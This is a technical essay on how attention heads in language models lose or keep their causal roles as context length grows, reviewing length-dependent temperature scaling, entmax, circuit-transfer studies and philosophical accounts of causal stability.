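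*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions. This is another reason why finding the same component in the circuits for two tasks is weak evidence that it plays the same role in both.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a broader test on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made 32 variants of four tasks, including one in which the prompt lists objects and their boxes and the model must output what a given box contains. The variants differed in the number of boxes (two to eight), the position in the list being queried, or the wording. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit found on one could reproduce the model's behaviour on the other. Circuits transferred in both directions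 for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

The number of competitors can't explain all these failures. One set of prompts always had eight boxes and varied only the position of the relevant one. The circuit that Qwen used for the first box reproduced 93 per cent of the model's lead for the right answer when the question was about that box, but only 27 per cent when it was about the eighth. More boxes didn't always make the task harder either. Qwen was right 68 per cent of the time with two boxes and 98 per cent with five.

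Rai and colleagues see the failures in both directions as their best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. A failure in one direction may only mean that one circuit contains the other. Each circuit also includes only the top 5 per cent of connections, so a connection may drop out because its effect shrank, even if its function hasn't changed.

### Interventions repeated at several lengths

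Even the altered prompts in these circuit studies are only a few sentences long, so they test additional strong competitors or new positions, not thousands of weak keys. Very few experiments repeat the same intervention on the same heads at several context lengths, partly because of the compute required. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits, and left out prompts with worked examples because the additional length would have roughly doubled the compute for each circuit.

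One exception is *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), which tested how retrieval heads depend on the frequencies of their rotary position embedding. It changed the same share of heads in one model at each context length and found that the model depended on those heads more as the context grew.

This is compatible with the calculation in which the example head's contribution falls from 3.86 to 0.36. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the short prompt because many heads contribute to it. Removing the example head leaves a lead of about 6, and the answer stays right. If the lead in the long prompt is only 0.3, removing a contribution of 0.36 makes the answer wrong. The head then has a larger effect on accuracy in the long prompt, although it contributes less than a tenth of what it did in the short one. Experimenters who compare prompt lengths therefore need to report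 the change in logits as well as in accuracy.

Interventions also need to cover enough heads. Qwen2.5-14B has 101 retrieval heads by this study's count. Changing about 30 per cent of them had an effect of only −0.045 on retrieval, compared with −0.585 for half of them and −0.975, close to a total loss, for all of them. An experiment on only the smallest group would have suggested that these heads hardly mattered.

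## Tests of length-dependent temperature and other repairs

In the 4,096-key prompt, the example head contributes only a tenth of what it does in the short prompt. It still scores the target 6 above every other key, so sharper attention would restore the contribution. Several researchers have therefore made the temperature fall as the number of keys grows.

### Multiplying scores by log n

The most common method multiplies every score by γ log n, where n is the number of visible keys and γ is a constant. If about n distractors each score D below the target before scaling, their combined attention weight is about n^(1 − γD) times the target's, as in the theory of equally similar competitors. This ratio shrinks to zero as n grows only if γD is greater than 1.

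In the example, setting γ to 1/log 16, or about 0.36, leaves the 16-key prompt unchanged. With a margin of 6, γD is then about 2.2. The multiplier for 4,096 keys is log 4,096 / log 16, which is exactly 3. The table gives the target's weight with and without the multiplier.

| Keys competing with the target | Scores unchanged | Scores multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,095, all 6 behind | 0.09 | above 0.999 |
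| One, 0.5 behind | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| One, 0.5 ahead | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 4,095, one of them 0.5 ahead and the rest 6 behind | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Scaling almost completely removes the effect of the weak keys. It also helps against a rival that scores slightly lower than the target, but it does harm when the rival scores higher. In the last row, the target's weight goes up, but the rival's weight rises from 0.13 to 0.82, so the head outputs mostly the wrong value instead of a blurred average.

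The choice of γ matters as much as the logarithm. The usual rule sets γ to 1/log N for a reference length N, often the training length. This keeps a head sharp only if the target's lead exceeds log N, in which case the target already gets more than half the attention at that length. With a reference length of 4,096, the lead must exceed 8.3. A head with a lead of 6 gives its target a weight of 0.09 at that length. At 131,072 keys, the weight would fall to 0.036 with scaling and 0.003 without.

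Theoretical results also differ on the growth rate. Hayase and Karakida note that proposed multipliers range from the square root of log n to the square of log n. *SharpDraft* (2026) derives a multiplier from a different requirement, that the top k keys keep the same total share of attention as at a reference length. It separates the effect of the number of keys from the effect of changes in the gap between those top keys and the rest. The method is for draft models, which are small models that propose tokens for a larger model to check. The larger model accepts these proposals less often as the generated text gets longer.

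Any of these multipliers can harm a head that needs to average broadly. If such a head's scores differ by at most 1, its highest-scoring key gets at most 2.7 times the weight of its lowest. Multiplying the scores by 3 raises that limit to 20. Only a head whose scores are exactly equal, as in the first layer of the PARITY construction, is unaffected.

### Changing the temperature of a trained model

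The easiest test is to leave a model's parameters alone and change the temperature when it runs. Veličković and colleagues did this for their maximum-finding head, with a temperature that depended on the entropy of the head's attention instead of the number of keys. They collected inputs in which the largest item did not have the highest score and found the temperature that gave the largest item the most weight. They then fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to predict this temperature from the entropy, and used it only where it sharpened attention.

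The entropy rule raised accuracy from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent on sets of 1,024 items, the largest gain at any size, and from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent on sets of 16,384. The gains were statistically reliable over ten training runs, but small. At 4,096 items, the rule added 2.3 points to the original head, whereas putting all the attention on the top-scoring item added almost 19 points to Mohsenvand's copies of the head.

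The formula may explain some of the shortfall. With its published coefficients, it never multiplies the scores by more than about 2.4. It stops sharpening once the entropy reaches about 6, equivalent to equal attention over some 400 keys, and gives no usable temperature beyond that. The example head has an entropy of 7.9 with 4,096 keys, so the formula would not help it.

Gao and colleagues tried a constant temperature of 0.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, using their Natural Questions prompts with repeated sentences as filler. Accuracy fell whatever the share of related passages. They suggest that the model's other computations had adapted to a temperature of 1 during training, so changing it did damage even where attention moved towards the right passage.

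The benefit to the target was also likely to be modest. With margins of 8.5 over filler and 2.5 over related passages, a temperature of 0.9 raises the target passage's calculated weight from 0.10 to 0.13 when a tenth of the passages are related. The same change sharpened attention throughout the model, including in heads that may need to stay broad. Gao and colleagues conclude that simple changes at inference cannot solve the problem, but one temperature applied to one model is weak evidence for that. They did not test sharpening only the retrieval heads.

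A length-dependent factor applied only at inference has worked in a different kind of model. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted Alibaba's Qwen3 models into a hybrid design called HypeNet. It keeps a quarter of the attention layers and replaces the others with recurrent layers, which summarise earlier text in a memory of fixed size. When the finished model runs, it multiplies the scores at position t by

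log(t + a) / log a

The experimenters chose *a* after training, by minimising the model's prediction loss on a set of documents, and got values between 500 and 900. With *a* = 500, the multiplier is 1 at the start of a text, 1.36 at position 4,096 and 1.89 at position 128,000, so it has little effect on short prompts.

The smallest HypeNet, with 2 billion parameters, scored 99.8, 97.8 and 44.8 per cent on three tests of finding a hidden item in 128,000 tokens. The Qwen3 model it came from scored 96.4, 24.8 and 14.8 per cent. These scores reflect the whole redesign, which also removed rotary position embedding from the attention layers. A separate comparison, published only as curves, isolates the multiplier's effect. Without the multiplier, HypeNet retrieved poorly from long texts. A constant multiplier of 1.5 improved retrieval, and the one that grows with position improved it more.

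A constant multiplier above 1 improved HypeNet but harmed Llama, possibly because the two models had trained on different context lengths. HypeNet's training ended on contexts of 16,000 tokens, so the longer tests gave its heads far more competing keys than they had adapted to. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on contexts as long as those in Gao and colleagues' test. If its heads had learned margins suited to that length, further sharpening would have helped less.

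### Training with the scaling in place

When a model trains with scaled scores, its queries and keys can adapt to the scaling. Chiang and Cholak tested this on FIRST, the task of deciding whether a string starts with a 1. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. Ordinary models trained on the shortest strings did barely better than guessing. With scores multiplied by log n, models trained at all four lengths reached perfect accuracy.

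This task suits the method. If the first symbol leads every other key by 1 before scaling, its weight becomes n / (2n − 1). This is always just over one half, so the other symbols combined can never outweigh it, however long the string is.

The benefit was smaller in translation from English to Vietnamese. Chiang and Cholak trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. Scaling raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, scaling made almost no difference, with scores of 32.6 without it and 32.5 with it. Scaling therefore recovered only a little of what the model lost on longer sentences.

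In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) turned the idea into a general replacement for softmax. Scalable-Softmax multiplies the scores by s log n, where n is the number of keys and each head learns its own s. As keys are added, the top key's weight tends to 1 if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1/s, and tends to 0 if the gap between the highest and lowest scores is less than 1/s. A head can therefore learn a large s to select one key or a small s to keep averaging over many.

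Nakanishi supported the choice of a logarithm with a preliminary experiment. A language model with 162 million parameters learned one multiplier, shared by all heads, for each context size from 1 to 1,024. The learned multipliers followed a logarithmic curve closely. This is good evidence that a model benefits from sharper attention as n grows up to the training length, but it does not show that the same curve is right at ten times that length.

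In the main experiment, Nakanishi trained models of the same size on about 419 billion tokens, again in contexts of 1,024. Scalable-Softmax lowered the final training loss by only about 0.008, but it made a much larger difference in a test of retrieving a seven-digit number assigned to a city. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, while the one with Scalable-Softmax still retrieved numbers fairly well at about 10,000 tokens. In 100 trials at 8,000 tokens, the Scalable-Softmax model also gave the number far more attention, and trials with more attention on the number tended to succeed.

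This comparison changed more than the number of keys, though, because Nakanishi raised the base of the models' rotary position embedding from 10,000 to 500,000 before testing, without retraining them. The ordinary model then did worse even on contexts of the length it had trained on. Some of Scalable-Softmax's advantage must therefore come from tolerating the altered position signal, and the experiment can't separate this from its resistance to dilution.

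A model switched to Scalable-Softmax only after training improved on the retrieval test, but it stayed well below the one that had used it from the start. Switching for the last eighth of training gave slightly better retrieval than switching afterwards. The late switch also raised the loss on short contexts, probably because Nakanishi set s to 0.168. That value keeps the multiplier near 1 on average over the training contexts, but at 10 keys the multiplier is only 0.39, which makes attention much more diffuse than the model was trained for.

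Letting each head add a learned constant to its multiplier made training slightly faster but retrieval from long contexts worse. The constant makes sharpness depend less on length, so a head can fit short training texts without learning a multiplier that grows enough with length. A lower training loss therefore does not reliably predict which form of scaling will work on longer texts.

Veličković and colleagues also found that a pretrained model had to be trained with their entropy-based rule for adapting the temperature. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a set of 30 algorithms, such as sorting and graph search, written out as text. Adding the rule only at inference did not work well. The inputs contain decimal numbers that span several tokens, so a head may need to attend to a group of tokens, but the rule pushes its attention towards a single token.

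Veličković and colleagues also used the rule during fine-tuning, and their curves show that the model improved on nearly all the algorithms at sizes beyond those in training. It got worse on a few, including heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees. These tasks take up much of the model's context, and the researchers suspect that the tasks fall outside the range in which they fitted the rule. This is consistent with the polynomial's behaviour at high entropy.

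### A separate scale for each head

A single multiplier applies the same sharpening to a head that fetches one fact and a head that summarises a page. *AdaRoPE* measures how much such heads differ by the effective number of keys they attend to, defined as 1 divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. In Llama-3-8B, one head in the first layer attended to a few hundred keys, and the number grew roughly in proportion to context length. A head in the thirtieth layer attended to only one or two keys at every length. Sharpening both by the same factor would help the second head slightly at most and could badly impair the first.

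*AdaRoPE* gives every head its own multiplier for a context of length L:

multiplier = (1/τ) × [log(1 + L/L₀)]^γ

Here τ sets the head's general temperature, γ sets how quickly attention sharpens, and L₀ is a reference length below which the multiplier stays constant. Each head also learns its own rotation frequencies for position embedding. In models trained from scratch, γ was highest in the first layer and averaged about 0.1 in most others. With γ at 0.1, increasing the length from L₀ to 8L₀ multiplies the scores by only 1.12, whereas the plain log n rule would multiply them by 1.23 if L₀ were 8,192.

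In one comparison, a 430-million-parameter model with the full method averaged 51.23 per cent on seven standard language tests. The average was 50.77 with no length scaling and 50.58 with a fixed logarithmic rule. These differences are too small to rank the methods confidently, and the tests use short prompts, where dilution is mild. The results do suggest that the fixed rule brings no benefit under those conditions.

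The evidence from long contexts is stronger. The researchers extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 tokens to 64,000 by training only the multipliers and rotation frequencies on 100 book samples. They compared it with YaRN, a standard method that rescales the frequencies and sets one temperature for all heads. The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests.

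| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unmodified | 82.4 | – | – | – |
| With YaRN | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| With *AdaRoPE* | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |

Llama could use different temperatures without retraining its main parameters, as long as each head got a suitable one. This weakens the conclusion that a trained model cannot tolerate a new temperature. However, the frequencies changed too, and YaRN had no training on the book samples.

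At 64,000 tokens, the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B scored 15.8 with the full method, 13.1 without the learned frequencies and 10.0 without the learned multipliers. The method lowered the model's score at 8,000 tokens from 48.5 to 30.1, but further training of the model together with the new parameters raised it to 51.9.

Vasylenko and colleagues found similar variety when they let every head in a 120-million-parameter model learn its own multiplier for each length. For many heads, a multiple of log n fitted the learned values poorly, and a formula with an adjustable power of log n fitted better. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tables of data, describes another option, where a small network computes the temperature from the query, regardless of context length. This would let one head sharpen its attention for some tokens and broaden it for others.

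Per-head scaling leaves the averaging heads unchanged, which is its main advantage over scaling every head the same way. It adds few parameters and little computation, but the heads have to learn their scales from suitable data. Like other temperature changes, it cannot correct a wrong ranking of the keys.

### Giving weak keys exactly zero weight

Entmax removes weak keys instead of shrinking their weights. Its formula has a parameter α greater than 1:

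weight = [(α − 1) × score − threshold]^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold is the value that makes the weights sum to one, and keys for which the bracketed term is negative get a weight of zero. As α approaches 1, entmax approaches softmax.

At α = 1.5, any key that scores 2 or more below the top key gets zero weight. In the example with a lead of 6, the target therefore gets a weight of exactly 1, whether there are 16 keys or four million. A distractor that scores close to the target still takes weight from it. If one distractor scores 0.5 below the target, the target gets 0.67 and the distractor 0.33. If it scores 0.5 above the target, the weights are swapped.

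Entmax also limits how much attention a large number of strong distractors can take from the target. Suppose the target's score exceeds all of theirs by D, with D below 2. If any distractor has a positive weight, the target's bracket must be at least D/2, so at α = 1.5 its weight is at least (D/2)². A target with a lead of 1 therefore keeps at least a quarter of the attention however many distractors there are, whereas under softmax its weight would tend to zero as their number grew. But this guarantee requires the target to rank first. If it scores 2 or more below a distractor, it gets no weight.

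A fixed threshold can also become too strict. Scores tend to spread more widely in longer texts, so more keys fall below the threshold, including some relevant ones. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore combined entmax with a learned multiplier that depends on the query and the length, and can sharpen or relax attention as n grows. The table compares the share of fully correct answers after training on sequences of 64 tokens.

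| Task and test length | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | Entmax | Entmax with learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 4,096 tokens | 97.8% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 99.2% |
| Recall, 16,384 tokens | 80.2% | 53.4% | 66.8% | 96.4% |
| Recall, 65,536 tokens | 3.0% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 76.7% |
| Reversing, 128 tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 99.8% |
| Reversing, 256 tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
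| Sorting, 256 tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.8% | 79.7% |

Plain entmax did worse than softmax on recall at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, so sparsity alone was not enough. Scalable-Softmax did worse than ordinary softmax on recall at all three lengths, which counts against treating log n scaling as a general remedy. Extrapolating too far could be part of the reason, since Scalable-Softmax's multiplier at 65,536 tokens is 2.7 times its value at the training length, compared with a rise of only a third in Nakanishi's longest retrieval tests. It can't be the whole reason, because Scalable-Softmax was the best method on copying at 4,096 tokens, scoring 95.8 per cent against 85.5 for softmax and 86.6 for entmax with the learned multiplier.

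The published results for plain entmax on copying fall to zero by 2,048 tokens. This would be the clearest sign that fixed sparsity can discard keys a task needs, but the first five values in the copying row are identical to those in the reversing row, so one of the rows may be a mistake.

All the results in the table come from models in which half the heads had no position encoding and the other half used ALiBi's distance penalty. With rotary embedding, which most large models use, no method scored above 66.9 per cent on recall at 128 tokens or above 4.5 per cent at 256. Position encoding therefore mattered more than the choice between softmax and entmax. The models were also small, and Vasylenko and colleagues say that sparse attention still needs testing at production scale.

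Replacing softmax also takes more engineering work. *TabICLv2* points out that the alternatives need specialised code and cannot use FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of attention. Vasylenko and colleagues use a separate fast implementation for entmax. Scaling the scores avoids this problem because a model can scale its queries before calling the existing attention code.

### Use in released models

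At least one widely used family of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen, has adopted log n scaling. *AdaRoPE* cites the 2023 technical report on the first Qwen models for a logarithmic multiplier and groups it with the methods that treat all heads alike. For the later Qwen3, the developers recommend YaRN on texts longer than the default limit of 40,960 tokens, and the HypeNet tests of Qwen3 followed that recommendation. YaRN's temperature depends on how far a user extends the context, not on how many keys a position can see, so it does not sharpen attention progressively along a prompt.

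These two cases don't establish how common length-dependent scaling is among the open-weight models of late 2026. Reading a model's published attention code would show whether that model uses it, because the multiplier has to appear there as a factor on the queries or the scores.

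## What this implies about the stability of a head's causal role

The example head contributes nine-tenths less to the answer on the long prompt than on the short one, although its parameters are the same. Whether the head has kept its causal role depends on which relation "role" refers to. Philosophers of science have drawn distinctions that help answer this, mostly using examples from biology and mechanics.

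### Invariance, stability and modularity

In *Law and Explanation in Biology*, the philosopher James Woodward (2001) calls a relation between a cause X and an effect Y invariant if it keeps holding under interventions on X, which are changes to X that can affect Y only through X. For example, stretching a spring twice as far makes it pull twice as hard, until the spring deforms or breaks, so the relation is invariant over a range of interventions. By contrast, a falling barometer correlates with storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, so that correlation isn't invariant under any intervention on the barometer.

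Stability concerns background conditions, meaning variables that don't appear in the relation. For instance, the spring's rule can fail in extreme heat, although temperature isn't one of its variables. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) compares two causes of a broken bottle. A rock that hits a bottle will break it at many times and places and in most weather. Scratching one's nose can also cause a bottle to break, but only if someone has promised to throw a rock at it on that signal. Both are causes, but only the first relation is stable, or "insensitive" in the paper's terms.

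A set of causal relations is modular to the extent that one can change without changing the others. Hausman and Woodward (1999), *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, developed this idea in an essay on how causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Woodward (2002), *What Is a Mechanism?*, gives the example of a block sliding down a slope. Greasing the slope changes the rule for friction but not the rule for gravity, and moving the slope somewhere with weaker gravity does the reverse. Woodward uses modularity to test whether someone has divided a mechanism into the right parts. If changing one part's rule always changes another's, the division is probably wrong.

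In *Modularity*, Nancy Cartwright (2001) argues that many causal systems aren't modular. In a toaster, a bolt joins the rack to a lever, so the rack must move exactly as the lever does. Nothing in an intact toaster moves the rack without the lever, yet the lever still causes the rack to move. She is attacking the version of modularity in which every effect has a cause that affects nothing else. Woodward treats modularity as a matter of degree.

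### One head at three levels

We can check whether the example head keeps its role by looking at three levels: the rule that scores keys, the share of attention each key receives, and the effect on the output. The table compares these levels across the two prompts, again assuming that the target's value contributes 4 at full weight.

| | 16 keys | 4,096 keys |
|---|---|---|
| Target's lead in score | 6 | 6 |
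| Target's weight ÷ one weak key's weight | 403 | 403 |
| Target's weight | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Contribution to the answer's logit | 3.86 | 0.36 |
| Extra contribution if the target's score rises by 1 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The ratio of two keys' weights is both invariant and stable while the scores stay fixed. Raising the target's score by 1 multiplies the ratio by 2.7, however many keys there are. But the ratio compares the target with only one competitor. As keys are added, the odds that attention goes to the target rather than to any other key fall from 27 to 1 in its favour to about 10 to 1 against.

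Raising the target's score increases both the share and the effect at either length, so the causal relation is invariant, but it is not stable because its strength depends on the other keys. The last row shows that this strength can increase even as the contribution shrinks. In the short prompt, the target already has nearly all the attention and can gain little more, whereas in the long one the same change in score adds over five times as much to the logit. If one experimenter removed the head's output and another changed a score, they could therefore disagree about whether the head matters more in long prompts.

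The softmax formula holds at every context length because it includes the number of keys as a variable. The claim that the head copies the target also depends on the number of keys, but leaves this condition unstated. Much of the apparent instability in the head's causal role comes from that omission.

### When the scores depend on the context

In later layers, even the scores can change with the surrounding text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's tool for inspecting heads, gives an example from the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave 0.87 of its attention from the word "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The word "a" has no connection to countries by itself, but an earlier head had attended from it to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related information into its vector. The later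 head tends to attend between things that don't belong together, so it responded to the mismatch between Zambia and Ivory Coast. When the experimenters replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

The replacement is good evidence that the head responds to whether the countries match. The evidence that the charity's name produced the score is less direct, because it comes from tracing what the earlier head wrote. Removing the name and measuring the weight again would test whether the name produced the score.

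Dilution in one layer can therefore lower scores in the next. Suppose that the target's whole lead of 6 comes from information an earlier head writes at its position, and that the earlier head's weight on its source falls from 0.96 to 0.09. If the lead shrinks in proportion, it falls to about 0.56, and with 4,096 keys the later head's weight on the target is 0.0004 instead of 0.09. This example is only illustrative, because other heads or layer normalisation could restore some of the lost signal.

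Where the experimenter adds the text also matters. In a left-to-right model, text inserted after the target can't change the information in the target's key, because the target's position can't attend to later text. The inserted text can still change the query, which comes after it. Text inserted before the target can change both the key and the query.

The rules remain modular, since someone could edit the earlier head's parameters without changing the later head's. But the score a given word receives isn't stable. A claim that a head "scores names highly" is therefore weaker than a claim about its parameters, and a researcher has to check it again in longer contexts.

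### Does the circuit survive a longer prompt?

Veličković and colleagues call it a myth that circuits perform sharp computations consistently across many diverse inputs. They define a function as sharp if its output depends on a constant number of inputs, however many there are. The maximum is sharp by this definition, unlike the average. They conclude that circuits that look sharp at the input sizes used in training are not robust at larger sizes.

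The fall from 0.96 to 0.09 supports this conclusion, but a head doesn't necessarily fail at the length used in training. With a lead of 6, the target's weight falls to one half at 404 keys, whatever the training length. Whether a head is classed as sharp also depends on how much weight an input needs to count. In a footnote, Veličković and colleagues suggest ignoring inputs whose weight is below some small threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the target is the only one of 4,096 keys that counts, since each distractor has a weight of about 0.0002. The head would still be classed as sharp, although 91 per cent of its attention goes to the distractors. That would change only beyond about 7,700 keys, when the target's own weight drops below the threshold.

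A head can follow the same rule and still lose its causal role when conditions change. The constant ratio of 403 is evidence that the rule stays the same. So is the effect of temperature, because tripling the scores brings the target's weight back above 0.999, which would be impossible if the head no longer scored the target above the other keys. But in a text of ten million equally weak keys, the same rule would give the target only 0.00004 of the attention. Removing the head there would have almost no effect on the answer through the loss of the target's contribution.

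Another reply is that a head's role, like a law in biology, should be stated with the range of conditions under which it holds. Under Mendel's law of segregation, half of an organism's sperm or egg cells carry one copy of a gene and half carry the other, but some gene variants get into more than half. The philosopher John Beatty argued that such generalisations aren't real laws, because they depend on how evolution happened to go. Woodward answers that they can still explain things. Mendel's law helps to explain how common a gene becomes in one population if it holds there and would keep holding under some changes in the gene's frequency or usefulness, even if it fails in another population.

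An ablation on eight-token prompts can explain what a model does on those prompts, whatever the head does in a long document. It is also valid to say that the example head gives the target most of its attention among up to 400 weak keys. But a range given in tokens is meaningful only for a stated kind of text, because the target's weight also depends on the strength of the competing keys. The target gets a weight of 0.61 in a 16-key prompt where one distractor scores 0.5 below it, and the same weight in a prompt of about 260 weak keys. The target's weight also falls gradually as keys are added, so any limit on the head's range is partly a choice.

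The third reply puts the competition inside the mechanism, so the thing to explain is the head together with its competing keys. Woodward's test for parts supports this. Keys fail the test if each is treated as a separate channel with its own rule for turning a score into a weight, because altering one channel alters the rules of the others. In the 16-key prompt, for example, a weak key has a weight of 0.0024. Removing the target before softmax raises that weight to 0.067, 28 times as much, though the weak key's score hasn't changed. The scores do pass the test, since an experimenter can add to one key's score without changing how the head computes any other. This suggests dividing the mechanism into separate scores followed by one shared step that normalises them.

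Cartwright's toaster example is a reason to keep counting individual weights as causes. The sum-to-one rule links the weights much as a bolt links the toaster's rack to its lever, but each weight still affects the output. Setting one weight to zero after softmax, like unbolting the rack, shows what that part does, but in a device that no longer works in the usual way.

This third view fits the example best, because the same formula gives all three weights (0.96, 0.61 and 0.09). Its drawback is that the unit can no longer be listed in a catalogue of heads, because it includes the prompt and, in later layers, the earlier heads that shape the scores. Stating a range is a practical way to summarise the formula for one kind of text, so the two views can be used together.

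Competition between keys may also be part of a head's function. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A above B. They had studied one query and one key at a time, which would miss any such logic. Suppose A scores 6 higher than B, and B scores 6 higher than every other key. With 16 keys, A gets 0.997 of the attention when it is present, and B gets 0.96 when A is absent. With 4,096 keys, A still gets 0.97, but B gets only 0.09, so the head mostly loses its fallback in the long prompt.

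### Roles that fade and roles that change

A head's role fades if the head contributes the same information more weakly, and changes if it contributes different information. Attention weights alone can't always distinguish the two. When the example head's weight on the target falls to 0.09, its role has merely faded if the distractors' value vectors cancel, but may have changed if they share a direction.

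Strong distractors can reverse a head's effect without changing how the head works. Suppose only two keys matter, the target and a distractor. With full attention, the target's value would add 4 to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and the distractor's would subtract 4. The head adds 0.98 to that lead if the target scores 0.5 higher than the distractor, and subtracts 0.98 if it scores 0.5 lower. Because the head copies mostly from the best match in both cases, "copies the best match" is a more stable description than "helps the right answer".

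Some heads have several unrelated roles from the start. Luger and colleagues re-examined an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had studied for its part in computing the width of a line of text. As previous work had found, the head attends from one line break to an earlier one. It also attends between the pieces of a long word, such as from "ability" back to "interpret", and between the pieces of a year, such as from "776" back to "1" in 1776.

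These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined. Someone who tested only line breaks would have described a real role but missed the other two. If one of those appeared in a longer text, it would be because the text contained a year or a long word, not because its length had changed the head. The behaviours also begin at different query positions, so adding text can trigger each one more often without making them compete directly.

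The behaviour with years also shows why a range needs testing. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and neither the examples, the attention patterns nor the analysis of individual scores revealed a limit within that span. But when the experimenters put different years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

A narrow test can also make a role look too specific. Another head in the same model was known for picking out the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were of that kind. It seems to copy content that the model has already marked as relevant, which it also does in dialogue and sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general role, but they examined only a handful of examples in detail. They also say long contexts need more work.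 Their cases show that roles vary with the kind of text, but not how roles vary with its length.

### Measures of stability across inputs

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns the idea into a number. A circuit's edges are the connections between a model's components. The measurement takes four steps:

1. Divide a task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits.
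2. For each subtask, measure how much removing each edge changes the model's performance.
3. Rank the edges by this effect and calculate the rank correlation between pairs of subtasks.
4. Average the correlations. If there are several ways to divide the task, take the lowest average.

Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2b on addition problems in which each number had one to eight digits, giving 64 subtasks. Linking subtasks whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more produced about five groups, including one in which the first number was longer and one in which the second was. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 formed one group, so the model seems to use some common components throughout. The groups corresponded to differences in accuracy. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change their sum, but it sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

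Whether a circuit should stay the same depends on whether the task does, so more stability isn't always better. In a test of logical expressions on Microsoft's phi-1.5, adding parentheses to expressions that contained only "not" changed the circuit and cut accuracy by 40 per cent, although the parentheses made no difference to the answer. In expressions that also contained "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuit changed there too, as it should, and accuracy held up better.

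Rank correlation ignores the size of effects, so this measure would not detect the fall from 0.96 to 0.09 if the other components lost influence in the same proportion. The ranking would stay the same, and the measured stability would be 1. The addition problems also differed by at most 14 digits, which is a small change in the number of keys. The method could still help with long contexts if researchers reported the size of each effect alongside its rank.

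Circuits can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model's mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated circuit discovery on resampled examples of the same task. The average overlap between the resulting circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was only 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an overlap of about 0.80. A difference between circuits from short and long prompts therefore means little until researchers compare it with the difference between repeated runs at one length.

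Even a reliable structural difference between circuits may not mean that they work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for copying common and rare words in five small language models. Yet the circuits worked on one another's words, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. The same methods could detect a difference, and did so in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules. By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that different sentence templates trigger different circuits, based on how GPT-2 small's circuits for verb agreement cluster by template.

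Clustering by template is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than a failure to transfer, because the circuits for different word frequencies also differed in structure. Transfer tests by Rai and colleagues suggest that measuring overlap is a poor substitute for testing transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for the few pairs that didn't transfer at all.

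A similar test could check whether a single head's role has only weakened in a long prompt or has also changed. An experimenter could take the head's output from the long prompt, rescale it to the norm of the head's output in the short prompt, and substitute it there. If the role has only weakened, the model should still give its original answer to the short prompt. If the answer changes, the head's output has probably changed in content as well as in strength.

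### What to report about a head

A claim about a head's role should give the target's margin over its strongest distractors, the range of key counts tested, and the number of keys at which the head's effect falls to half. If all the distractors have the same margin and the scores stay fixed, the last of these is

keys at half effect = 1 + exp(margin / temperature) + 2 × (keys in the starting prompt − 1)

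The table applies this to the example head and two variants, starting from 16 keys. The second row also includes the strong distractor's separate term.

| Margins | Target's weight with 16 keys | Keys at half effect | Target's weight with 4,096 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distractors 6 behind | 0.96 | 434 | 0.09 |
| One 0.5 behind, the rest 6 behind | 0.61 | 678 | 0.085 |
| All distractors 10 behind | 0.999 | about 22,000 | 0.84 |

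The half-effect length is misleading by itself. It is longer for the head with a strong distractor than for the first head, but only because the head with the distractor starts from a lower weight. Reporting the margin shows this. The tested range also matters, because the first and third heads look almost the same with 16 keys, and a calculated half-effect length assumes that scores stay the same as keys are added.

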